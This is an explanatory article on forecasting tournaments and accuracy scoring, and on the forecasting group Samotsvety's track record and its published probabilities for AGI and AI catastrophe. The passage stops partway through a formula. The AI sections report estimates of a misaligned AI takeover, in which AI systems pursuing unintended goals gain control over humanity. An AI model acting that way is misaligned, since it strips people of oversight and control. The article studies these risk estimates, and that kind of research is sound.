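# Superforecasters and forecasting groups in the making of AI scenarios

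## Forecasting tournaments and how accuracy is scored, 2011–2019

A superforecaster is someone whom the organisers of a forecasting tournament have recognised for unusually accurate predictions. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team based at the University of Pennsylvania, which gave it to its best volunteers from 2012. Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, now also awards the title. Tournament questions are narrow, such as whether a named leader will leave office by a certain date, and most are settled within a year. Since 2022 some superforecasters have turned to the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence, a longer-term and much less clearly defined question. Members of Samotsvety, a small forecasting group with a strong tournament record, have published probabilities for it. Some forecasters have also helped to write, review or supply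 numbers for scenarios, which describe one way the future could go as a series of connected events with dates. The best known is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025.

Forecasters bring to a scenario, first of all, a set of accuracy scores. How much weight those scores deserve depends on the questions the forecasters answered and how the scores were calculated.

### The tournament

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political experts in the 1980s, and in 2005 he reported on about 29,000 predictions by 284 of them. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014), the experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. "Foxes", who drew on many small ideas, did better than "hedgehogs", who extended one big idea to everything. But the experts had little reason to try hard, because Tetlock had promised them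 anonymity to get them to take part, and there was no public winner or loser.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, then funded a forecasting contest through its *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* programme. The programme aimed to make the agencies' forecasts more accurate, precise and timely by finding better ways to draw out and combine many people's judgments. Five university-based teams entered in 2011. Each had to submit a probability every day for every open question, using any method it liked. Topics included the price of Brent crude, clashes in the East China Sea and whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Each question had a deadline and a rule for question resolution, which means settling the question once the outcome is known. IARPA posed more than 500 questions over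 four years, according to Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues in *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model*, and only the Good Judgment Project remained in the contest after the second year.

Tetlock ran the project with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. They recruited through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and they required a bachelor's degree and about two hours of psychological and political tests. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. Most of the 2,246 people who began Year 1 were American, and most were men. Anyone who answered at least 25 questions got $150 at the end, regardless of accuracy.

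The project was also an experiment in which the organisers randomly assigned volunteers to twelve conditions, combining three kinds of training with four ways of working. Volunteers received no training, a module on scenarios, or a module on probability, and each module took about 45 minutes. They worked alone, alone while seeing the crowd's forecasts, in a team, or in a prediction market, where people trade contracts whose value depends on the outcome. After Year 1, the organisers chose the five best people from each condition as the first superforecasters, 60 in all and roughly the top 2%, and put them into five elite teams of twelve.

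### Scoring a probability

A single forecast is hard to judge, because events correctly given an 80% probability still fail to happen 20% of the time. Accuracy is therefore averaged over many questions, usually with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The score for each question is (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's Brier score is the mean over all questions, with lower scores being better and zero being perfect.

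If a forecaster gives ten events an 80% chance each and eight of them happen, the penalty is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for each of the eight and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 for each of the other two. The penalties total 1.60, so the average score is 0.16. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance scores 0.25, whatever happens.

Mellers and colleagues used Brier's original version, which adds the squared errors for both outcomes, "it happens" and "it does not", so it runs from 0 to 2. For yes-or-no questions, its scores are double those of the 0–1 version, so 0.16 becomes 0.32, and the score for always forecasting 50% rises from 0.25 to 0.50. Some forecasting platforms use the 0–2 version and others the 0–1 version, so two published records may not be comparable until the 0–2 scores are halved.

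A good score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 80% of the events given an 80% chance happen. Discrimination is the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. Technical papers often call it "resolution", which is easy to confuse with question resolution. In the ten forecasts above, the forecaster said 80% every time and 80% of the events happened, so the forecasts have perfect calibration but no discrimination. Anyone who knew only the base rate, the overall share of such events that happen, could have made the same forecasts.

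Now take a second forecaster facing 100 questions of the same sort, 80 of which will come true. This one says 90% on 80 questions, and 72 of those events happen; on the other 20 the stated probability is 40%, and 8 happen. The calibration is again perfect, but the Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.12, because this forecaster could tell some of the likelier events from the less likely ones. The general formula is

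Brier score = calibration error + *b*(1 − *b*) − discrimination,

where *b* is the base rate. The middle term belongs to the questions and is the same for everybody who answers them. It is also why a raw score means little by itself. Someone who answers only easy questions, with base rates near 0 or 1, will have a lovely Brier score. Analysts often use a relative Brier score for this reason: a forecaster's score compared with other people's on the same questions, with anything below zero meaning better than they did.

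The Brier score has another property that matters when people know somebody is marking them. It is "proper": a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating an honest belief. Suppose you believe an event has probability *p* and you report *q*. Your expected loss is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

You control only the first term on the right, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. If you believe the probability is 70%, reporting 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.30. If the penalty were the distance from the outcome without squaring, reporting 70% would average 0.42 and reporting 100% only 0.30, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

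The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is −ln(*f*) when the event happens and −ln(1 − *f*) when it does not, and it punishes confident errors far more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it 10%, the Brier penalty is 0.81 and the log penalty is 2.30. If the forecaster gave it 0.1%, the Brier penalty rises only to 0.998, close to its maximum of 1, while the log penalty triples to 6.91. A 0% forecast for an event that happens receives an infinite log penalty, which no later forecasts can offset, so researchers who use the log score usually reset such forecasts to about 1% before scoring them.

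Rare events are hard to score with any of these measures. Suppose a forecaster gives 2% to each of 100 unrelated events. If 2% is right, two of them should happen on average, though there is a 13% chance that none does. If the true rate is 5%, there is still about a 12% chance of seeing two or fewer. A hundred resolved questions therefore cannot reliably separate a good forecaster from a bad one. With 500 questions, the expected counts are 10 and 25, with typical deviations of about 3 and 5, so the two cases can usually be distinguished, but few people have ever answered 500 questions at 2%. Kokotajlo (2019) notes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that the organisers of the IARPA tournament picked questions whose reasonable answers lay somewhere between 10% and 90%. The tournament therefore provides little evidence about how well people forecast rare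 events, and superforecasters' records come mostly from questions in the middle of the scale.

### What the project found

The Good Judgment Project won by a wide margin. Its best combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% on 86.2% of all question-days, and they beat the simple average of a control group, whose members worked alone and untrained, by 60%. Tetlock and colleagues attribute gains of roughly 10% each to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, to training, and to teams and markets. They attribute the largest gain, 35%, to the statistical methods used to pool the forecasts. These included "extremizing", which pushes the average away from 50% because each person holds only part of the evidence and so hedges more than the group as a whole should.

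Individuals' scores in Year 2 show how working conditions affected accuracy. These scores use the 0–2 version and cover questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Condition | Forecasts in first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
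| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last week. Most of their advantage came from better discrimination, though they were also better calibrated. They also worked much harder. A superforecaster made 7.8 predictions per question on average, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams, and answered 95 questions, compared with 61.

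Even the best forecasters could be surprised. In Year 1, forecasters were asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near the base rate of 20% and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained forecasters working alone.

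If the top 2% of forecasters in Year 1 had simply been lucky, their accuracy should have fallen back toward the average in Year 2. Mellers and colleagues found no such decline, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports none for two years in a row. Kokotajlo's review of the evidence reports some regression to the mean, with about 70% of superforecasters keeping their status from one year to the next. Across all forecasters, one year's accuracy correlated with the next at 0.65, which is high for a skill of this kind. The two accounts can both be right, because the project moved its best forecasters into elite teams just as it began to watch for regression, and the benefit of working in those teams could have masked it. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), using data from a later tournament, also describe forecasting skill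 as a stable trait in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*.

The evidence for training and teamwork is weaker. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* re-analyses the same two years with a statistical model that tries to separate a person's underlying ability from other influences on the score. When the model controlled for those influences, the effects of teaming and training shrank, disappeared or, in some cases, reversed. It also found that habits of strategic responding set superforecasters apart, which makes it hard to say what their skill consists of. Their accuracy is not in doubt, but whether a 45-minute course or a team can produce it in other people is less settled than the project's first papers suggested.

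### Longer horizons

All of this concerns the near future. Questions in the first two years stayed open for an average of 102 days and a maximum of 418. Kokotajlo cites an encouraging result from the full four years, that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. His report, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), is mostly a list of reasons why the evidence is poor. Old forecasts were often too vague to score. One forecast in a 1964 study was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate "reliable" meant. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was unusual in being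 precise enough to check. Even precise forecasts seldom came with a probability, so their calibration couldn't be measured, or with a simple baseline for comparison, so nobody could tell whether they had been hard. In most cases, nobody seems to have planned to check them. Muehlhauser thought Tetlock's two projects came closest to avoiding these faults, but most of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead.

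Tetlock's older study included a few very long forecasts, and the 25-year ones came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also judged whether various borders would change.

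The specialists did well on nuclear weapons. Their Brier scores (0–1 version) were 0.02 at five years, 0.03 at ten and 0.05 at twenty-five, against 0.03, 0.06 and 0.08 for educated non-specialists. A rule that always gave the true base rate scored 0.02, 0.09 and 0.10, though nobody in 1997 knew what that rate would be. In their twenty-five-year forecasts, the specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the cases that came about and 9% to those that did not. Expertise made no difference on borders, where both groups scored 0.06, 0.07 and 0.15. These scores were somewhat better than the base rate's but worsened sharply between ten and twenty-five years.

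So accuracy does not simply vanish after five years. Many readers of Tetlock's 2005 book had supposed that it did, but the book offered no data on the point. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the new test was favourable to forecasters. They chose slow-moving variables with known causes to give forecasters a "sporting chance", the samples were tiny, and the quarter-century was fairly placid. A nuclear programme also leaves traces for years, and the physics of a bomb does not change, so forecasters have more to go on than they would for a technology that nobody has yet built.

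Two of their other findings bear on any forecast that spans decades. The first is that people underestimate how quickly risk accumulates. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, yet most people who started at 10% or more raised their later estimates too little. The specialists came closest to the correct figure. The second concerns nuclear war. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave it a 5% chance within ten years, and the others gave it 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better, but a single outcome can't show which group judged the risk correctly. If a war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, by a wider margin on the log score than on the Brier score.

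### Forecasts and scenarios

In a forecasting tournament, a forecast is a probability attached to a question that someone can settle. Scenarios have a different origin, in the work of Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. He wrote out step by step how a nuclear war might begin and what might follow, so that officials would think through choices they preferred to avoid. In 1967 Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which set alternative futures side by side. It also listed technical innovations they considered likely by the end of the century. These at least could be checked, as Muehlhauser did for some of them in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016).

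The oil company Shell took up scenario planning around 1970. Its planners, led by Pierre Wack, gave managers a small set of contrasting stories about the oil market, including one in which producing countries forced a sharp rise in prices. The 1973 oil shock made the exercise famous. Shell's planners generally refused to say how probable each story was, because a manager who hears that one future has a 60% chance will plan for that one and forget the others. They wanted the company to be ready for any of them. On this view, a set of scenarios succeeds if it helps people notice sooner which world they are in. Scenarios without probabilities can't be given a Brier score, and people who have tried to combine scenario planning with probability forecasting have had to decide exactly what each probability applies to.

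The Good Judgment Project tested training in both scenarios and probability. Its scenario module taught volunteers to imagine more futures and to use decision trees. This improved accuracy in Year 1, but less than the probability module, the only one the project kept for Year 2. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the first-named author of *AI 2027* (2025), took a similar view of storytelling in 2019. Kokotajlo wrote that thinking through a detailed scenario, adjusting it until it seems plausible and then giving it a matching probability was an unpromising method by itself, though Tetlock saw some use in setting one story against another.

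## Samotsvety's record and its AI forecasts, 2020–2024

Five years after the IARPA contest ended, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, launched Foretell, a crowd-forecasting tournament site that applied the contest's methods to technology policy. CSET explained in *Future Indices* that experts' big-picture predictions are hard to build on or argue with, and that it wanted a crowd to put probabilities on specific near-term questions connected with them. Foretell later became INFER, which is now the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

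Samotsvety began as the team that Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland entered in Foretell, where it won the first two seasons. Yagudin runs Arb Research. Sempere was a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, and Lifland had worked on applying AI to open-ended reasoning.

The founders then invited other people with strong records and sensible comments. Most came from Good Judgment Open, the public forecasting site of Good Judgment Inc., and a few from INFER and from Metaculus, a site that pools its users' probabilities. Some joined through social connections, and Samotsvety acknowledges that these additions tilted the group toward effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many people in the movement regard AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. By 2024 the group listed sixteen forecasters, eight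 of them as superforecasters. It listed none of the three founders as superforecasters, so Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, came to that project with a record made mainly on INFER and Metaculus.

### What the scores measure

Samotsvety reports a team score of −0.912 for 2020, against −0.062 for the runner-up. In 2021 it scored −3.259, against −0.889 for the runner-up and −0.267 for a group that INFER called "Pro Forecasters".

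These are relative Brier scores, so lower is better. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, which describes the same measure, compares the median score to par in golf. Suppose a forecaster scores 0.10, 0.40 and 0.05 on three questions where the median forecaster scores 0.30, 0.35 and 0.25. The differences are −0.20, +0.05 and −0.20, which add up to −0.35.

The leaderboards show the total, which the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls a cumulative score. Samotsvety's 2021 figure of −3.259 is almost certainly a total. It cannot be an average, because two forecasters' Brier scores on one question can differ by at most 2, even on the 0–2 version of the score. A total rewards both accuracy and the number of questions answered, so someone who beats the crowd by a little on a hundred questions can finish ahead of someone who beats it by a lot on five.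 Samotsvety does not publish the number of questions behind each total.

In March 2022 the writer Scott Alexander introduced the group to a much larger audience through his blog, Astral Codex Ten. His post *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* described the team as "around twice as good as the next-best team" on the relative Brier score, a line Samotsvety still quotes on its front page. The ratio in the published scores was higher in both seasons. Samotsvety's total was about 15 times the runner-up's in 2020 and 3.7 times in 2021.

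No such ratio can show that one team is "twice as good", because the zero point of a relative score depends on the crowd. If team A averages a squared error of 0.20 per question, team B 0.25 and the median forecaster 0.30, the teams' relative scores are −0.10 and −0.05. A looks twice as good as B, though its squared error is only 20% smaller. If the median then improves to 0.26 and both teams' errors stay the same, the relative scores become −0.06 and −0.01, and A looks six times as good. The INFER results do support the conclusion that Samotsvety won by a wide margin in two successive years, against teams answering questions on the same site.

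Individual scores on Good Judgment Open are easier to interpret because the group publishes each member's Brier score beside the median. The ratio of the two is the same on the 0–1 and 0–2 scales.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Mann | 0.156 | 0.246 | 0.63 |
| Tolga Bilge | 0.164 | 0.254 | 0.65 |
| Misha Yagudin | 0.185 | 0.275 | 0.67 |
| Nuño Sempere | 0.206 | 0.290 | 0.71 |
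| Vidur Kapur | 0.276 | 0.372 | 0.74 |
| Eli Lifland | 0.230 | 0.301 | 0.76 |

Kapur has the worst raw score here but a better ratio than Lifland, because Kapur's questions were harder for everybody. The twelve members with published ratios range from 0.63 to 0.82 and average about 0.73, so a typical member's squared error was about a quarter smaller than the median forecaster's. That is a solid advantage over the users of a public website, many of whom forecast casually.

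Samotsvety compiled this record itself, and parts of it are inconsistent. It lists the three founders as finishing fifth, sixth and seventh individually in 2020, but Lifland's own entry lists him first in both seasons. The entries carry different dates, so later changes to the leaderboard may explain the mismatch. The group acknowledges that it ranked fourth on the betting site Insight Prediction in September 2022 because of a single large bet that Russia would invade Ukraine. The record also reflects a selection effect, since the founders invited people because of their high scores, and some of those scores must have owed something to luck.

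Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) gives stronger evidence, because it reports on a contest that somebody outside the group designed and scored. The contest had fifty questions about the coming year and about 3,300 entrants in its main round. Samotsvety's forecasts reached the 98th percentile, ahead of the pooled forecasts of the participating superforecasters, whose median member reached the 70th. Metaculus did better than Samotsvety, at the 99.5th. Alexander cautions that one Samotsvety member did the work and then checked it with the others, so it was hardly a team effort. The group also submitted its answers late for legal reasons, so Alexander had to trust that it had made them in January.

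### Two forecasts under examination

Averages don't show how a forecaster reasons, but Samotsvety published long explanations for a few of its forecasts. Two of these drew detailed criticism, one from an outside expert and the other from the forecaster who made it.

In early March 2022, about two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, some people in the effective altruism movement were wondering whether to leave large cities. Samotsvety (2022) gathered eight forecasters, five of whom were members at the time, and asked them to estimate the risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London within the next month. Their pooled estimate was 24 micromorts, or a 24-in-a-million chance of death. That is an expected loss of about ten hours for a person with fifty years left to live, and the group did not recommend leaving.

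The forecasters split the question into four steps and multiplied the results. J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear specialist at the think tank New America who had worked in the US Senate on approval of the New START arms treaty, wrote a reply with his own number for each step. Josh Rosenberg, who worked with Tetlock's research team, edited it. Scoblic and Rosenberg set the two sets of estimates side by side:

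| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO exchange nuclear fire within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| If so, a nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% |
| If so, an informed resident has failed to get out | 25% | 70% |
| If so, that resident dies | 78% | 78% |
| Product | 0.0024% | 0.037% |

Scoblic's risk estimate is about fifteen times Samotsvety's because the two forecasts differ by factors of 1.5, 3.6 and 2.8 on the three steps. This is a general hazard of splitting a question into a chain of steps, since moderate disagreements in the same direction multiply into a large one.

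Most of the argument concerned escalation. The forecasters put the chance of London being hit at 18% once Russia and NATO had begun firing nuclear weapons at each other, which implies an 82% chance that it would not be. Strategists have disputed since the start of the Cold War whether anyone could contain such a war, and Scoblic thought the forecasters had confidently taken a side without saying why. London is also a seat of government, which Russian doctrine treats as a target. Scoblic's other complaint was factual: the group had justified its low starting estimate partly by "new de-escalation methods", but linked to an article about the Moscow–Washington hotline, which dates from 1963.

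Yagudin and Sempere answered that their readers were the sort of people who would leave early, and that this alone accounted for a factor of about three. They added that Scoblic had started from a published baseline of 0.38% a year, an arithmetic average of other people's estimates. Averaging them differently gave 0.13%. Scoblic accepted that the averaging point lowered his figure somewhat, and that people who followed a strict plan for leaving would be more likely to escape.

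They did not settle how to reason without precedents. Yagudin and Sempere denied that ignorance should push an estimate toward 50%, arguing that total ignorance about four possible outcomes (an isolated accident, a war contained in Ukraine, one contained in Europe, or one that reaches London) gives each 25%. Scoblic replied that the estimate depends on how the outcomes are divided. Splitting "contained in Ukraine" into one battlefield, one region and the whole country lowers the chance for London, though nobody has learned anything about nuclear war. The same objection applies to any event without a track record of its own.

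Samotsvety's figures imply a 0.012% chance of a nuclear strike on London that month, and Scoblic's imply 0.068%. No strike occurred, but this is almost no evidence about who was right. Both forecasters gave that outcome a probability above 99.9%, so it favours Samotsvety by a factor of only about 1.0006. In October, Samotsvety (2022) raised its estimate for London slightly and gave a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon of any type in Ukraine within a year. Russia did not, but the result of a single question at 16% is only slightly more informative.

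The group's other case, *Moore v. Harper*, had a clear result. It was a dispute over congressional districts in North Carolina, where the state's Supreme Court had struck down a map drawn by the legislature. Greg Justice, a member of Samotsvety, gave an 81% chance that the US Supreme Court would reject the broad theory that state legislatures have sole power over election rules but still overturn the state court's ruling. In June 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected the theory and let the ruling stand. It held that state courts may exercise "ordinary judicial review" over such rules, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s note on the case. The forecast's Brier score is 0.66, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

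In Samotsvety's *1-Year Post-mortem Analysis* (2023), Justice does not excuse his failed forecast by saying that the 19% chance came up, since anyone can excuse any forecast that way. He had begun with a base rate: the Supreme Court upholds state courts in only 24% of the cases it hears. Narrower base rates, such as those for civil rights cases or close votes, averaged 26%, so they would not have corrected his forecast. The case was unusual in a way that mattered, because overturning the ruling would have required the justices to write a workable rule about how far state courts may go, and they had discussed at length how hard that was. Justice had studied their ideology closely and paid too little attention to this practical problem. His research led him to lower his estimate from 24% to 19%, when he should have raised it.

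He also describes becoming more confident in several of his forecasts as he read more about the subject, even when little of the reading was relevant to the question. The same bias could affect Samotsvety's AI forecasts, since its members read a good deal about AI.

### The AI forecasts of September 2022

The group's AI forecasts grew out of several weekly meetings in which members discussed *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about whether advanced AI systems might take power from humanity. Nearly everyone gave at least a 5% chance that this would happen by 2070, and many gave 10% or more. Lifland had expected much more scepticism. A reader then asked for the group's numbers, and the FTX Foundation, a grant-maker, sent three questions.

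Lifland surveyed eleven forecasters, including himself, and Samotsvety published the pooled results in September 2022. He calculated a separate figure for the five who had not been deeply involved in effective altruism before joining Samotsvety.

| Question | All eleven | The five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
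| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI comes by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |

In a misaligned takeover, AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend gain control over humanity. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. For both questions, the forecasters assumed that no other catastrophe would come first. The FTX Foundation defined AGI as AI that transforms the world as profoundly as cheap, full substitutes for human labour would. The last row is a conditional forecast and covers every kind of existential catastrophe that AI might cause, including deliberate misuse, so its 38% is not directly comparable with the 25% in the first row.

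The five newcomers to effective altruism were, if anything, more confident than the whole group that powerful AI would arrive this century. But they put the probability of AI takeover at 14%, little more than half the whole group's figure. The comparison cannot isolate the movement's influence, since several of the five had become more involved after joining. It also rests on very few people. Lifland dropped the highest and lowest forecasts before pooling, and if he did the same for the subgroup, its takeover figure came from only three forecasters.

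The widest disagreement was inside the group, where one member put the chance of takeover at 3% and another at 91.5%. In odds, these are about 1 to 32 and 11 to 1, a difference of a factor of roughly 350. The members had no time to write up their reasons, so Lifland could not publish them, and readers could not see why the two estimates differed.

### AGI by 2030

Four months later Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked for an update. Samotsvety's members met on 21 January 2023 and adopted a new definition of AGI, based on a Metaculus question. It required a machine to pass a version of the Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and with people and try to tell them apart. The judges try in good faith to expose the machine, and the people try in good faith to prove that they are human. The people are in the top 5% in general and specialised knowledge and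 can consult experts. The machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the people. Samotsvety conceded that an AI might still fail the test long after it had become enormously capable, and told its forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition.

Eight members put the probability of AGI arriving by 2030 at 39%, 28%, 26%, 35%, 40%, 33%, 20% and 23%, with a mean of 31%. The mean probability was 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Each forecaster also gave a median year, the year by which AGI was 50% likely to have arrived. These averaged 2041. Two answers, 2050 and 2060, raised the average; the other six were between 2034 and 2039.

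The group also combined the eight probabilities by taking the geometric mean of their odds, its usual method. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, *p*/(1 − *p*). The method has three steps: convert each probability to odds, multiply the *n* odds together and take the *n*th root, and convert the result back into a probability. In symbols,

*O* = [ *p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) × … × *pₙ*/(1 − *pₙ*) ]^(1/*n*), and pooled probability = *O*/(1 + *O*).

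The eight 2030 forecasts, expressed as odds, are 0.639, 0.389, 0.351, 0.538, 0.667, 0.493, 0.250 and 0.299. Their geometric mean is 0.429, which gives a pooled probability of 0.429/1.429, or 0.30.

That is almost the same as the ordinary mean, because the eight forecasters were close together. The choice of method matters more when they are far apart. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 50%, the ordinary mean is 25.5%, and it would barely change if the first had said 0.01%. The geometric mean of odds would fall from 9% to 1%, so it reflects the difference between "rare" and "practically impossible". It also treats new evidence consistently. If news doubles each forecaster's odds, the pooled odds double too, which is not generally true when probabilities are averaged.

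A drawback of this pooling method is that one extremely low estimate can sharply lower the result. In the London forecast, individual estimates ran from 0.0001 to 112.5 micromorts. The published figure of 24 excluded the highest and lowest estimates; with both included, the pooled figure was 3.1. Dropping the extremes is a reasonable precaution, but here it raised the published figure about eightfold.

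### From base rates to year-by-year reasoning

In September 2022, the group gave a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042. By January 2023, its average forecaster gave about a 50% chance by 2041. Samotsvety attributes the change to more time spent on the arguments, experience with the newest AI systems and a different way of thinking about the question.

Some members had relied on very abstract base rates. Laplace's rule of succession says that after *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next try is 1/(*n* + 2). If every year of AI research since 1956 counts as a failed attempt, there had been 67 failures by the end of 2022. The rule then gives 1.4% for the next year and about 10% for the eight years to the end of 2030. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* refines this method, partly by starting from a lower chance of success, and gives 6% for 2030. These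 methods don't depend on any view of how AI works, so a year of rapid progress barely changes their estimates.

By January 2023 Samotsvety's members had come to rely mostly on the inside view, which means reasoning from the details of the case. They considered year by year how AI might progress, how likely a slowdown was and whether China might go to war over Taiwan. They thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely without a blockade or invasion of the island. Some still gave substantial weight to the older methods, but their pooled forecast of a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 was five times Davidson's figure, so most of it must have come from the inside view.

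Scenario writers also work through the future year by year. This helps because each step raises questions that can be settled sooner, about investment, chips or a possible war. But nobody had tested whether the group's members were better than other people at combining such steps into a forecast spanning decades. Justice's post-mortem also illustrates that a long inside-view analysis can make a forecaster more confident without improving the forecast.

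The new definition makes the comparison with September less clear, since passing a strict Turing test and transforming the economy could come years apart. The number of forecasters also fell from eleven to eight. It is therefore hard to say how much of the shift came from forecasters changing their minds.

In Epoch AI's review of AI timelines, staff rated how far they trusted various forecasts. Among the forecasts based on judgment, Samotsvety's new one received a weight of 0.40, more than Metaculus (0.23) or a 2022 survey of 738 AI researchers (0.08). These weights were the staff's opinions about who was likely to be well calibrated, and nobody could yet check them against results. Epoch also fitted its own curves to the eight Samotsvety members' answers and got a median of 2043.

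### Catastrophe within ten years

In October 2024 seven Samotsvety members made forecasts for Sentinel, a team that watches for early signs of global disasters. They estimated the chance of different kinds of catastrophe directly killing more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. They put war at 23%, a natural pandemic at 22%, AI at 10%, biological weapons at 2.2% and an asteroid at 0.02% (Samotsvety, 2024). The categories overlap, so a war that AI helped to cause could count under both war and AI.

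Six people answered the AI question, giving probabilities of 10%, 1%, 40%, 16%, 2% and 35%. Taking the geometric mean of their odds gives a headline figure of 9.7%, a little over half the 17% that the ordinary mean would have given.

One forecaster started from a 40% chance of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within ten years. The forecaster put the chance of a million deaths from AI in some year at 70% if that happened and 20% if it didn't, which gives an overall chance of 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40. Another admitted wavering between 0.2% and 20%. At least one was unsure whether to count AI-caused wars under AI. This uncertainty is large because most of the forecasters thought war more likely than any disaster from AI alone.

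The members also gave 21% to "the unexpected", meaning catastrophes not on their list. One member wrote that this was worrying, because reasoning with probabilities fails when the right possibility is missing from the set.

### From a short record to a long forecast

Samotsvety's AI numbers attracted attention because of its record on other questions. The argument for trusting them on that ground has several premises:

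1. The members have been more accurate than most people on questions that came due within about a year.
2. Their accuracy reflects lasting skill and not mainly luck.
3. The same skill works over decades.
4. It works for a technology that has no close precedent.
5. The members reach their views independently enough for pooling to cancel many of their errors.

If all this holds, Samotsvety's pooled forecast of AGI, or of a catastrophe caused by it, deserves more weight than one from a comparable group without a track record.

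The evidence for Samotsvety's past accuracy is good, even after discounting it because the group compiled most of it. Skill explains much of that accuracy. Five of the fifteen top scorers in Alexander's 2022 contest entered again the next year and placed at the 88th percentile on average. They still did much better than the typical entrant but were no longer near the top, so their first result was partly luck. Samotsvety's two large wins on INFER, followed by a high placing on questions Alexander chose, would be hard to produce by luck alone.

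The time horizon is a more serious difficulty. Samotsvety points out that its record comes mostly from questions on geopolitics and technology that resolve within twelve months. Forecasters who get an answer every few weeks can learn that their 80% should have been 70%, but nobody who makes a forecast for 2100 will be able to learn from the result. The 25-year forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues scored show that some long-range accuracy is possible, especially among specialists on nuclear proliferation. But nobody had chosen those forecasters for their success on short-range questions, so the study cannot show whether people who forecast well over one year also do so over twenty-five.

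AI's novelty also weakens the argument. A skilled forecaster facing an election or a court case can look up how similar cases ended and then adjust. When there are no similar cases, the answer depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities, as Scoblic's dispute with the group shows. The spread of forecasts about AI points to the same problem. If skill on short questions led reliably to the right probability of takeover, eleven people who had discussed the same report should not have given estimates ranging from 3% to 91.5%. At least some of them must be far from the best estimate, and we cannot tell which ones from their past scores. Trusting the pooled 25% therefore means trusting the averaging as much as the forecasters.

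Pooling forecasts works best when forecasters make different mistakes, but Samotsvety's members may have made similar ones. They chose whether to take part, and the group acknowledges that members who considered AI important may have been more likely to do so. Most had also read or skimmed Carlsmith's report or watched a talk about it, so an error in the report could have led them to make the same mistake.

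A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let each of *n* forecasters have an error with variance σ², and let any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

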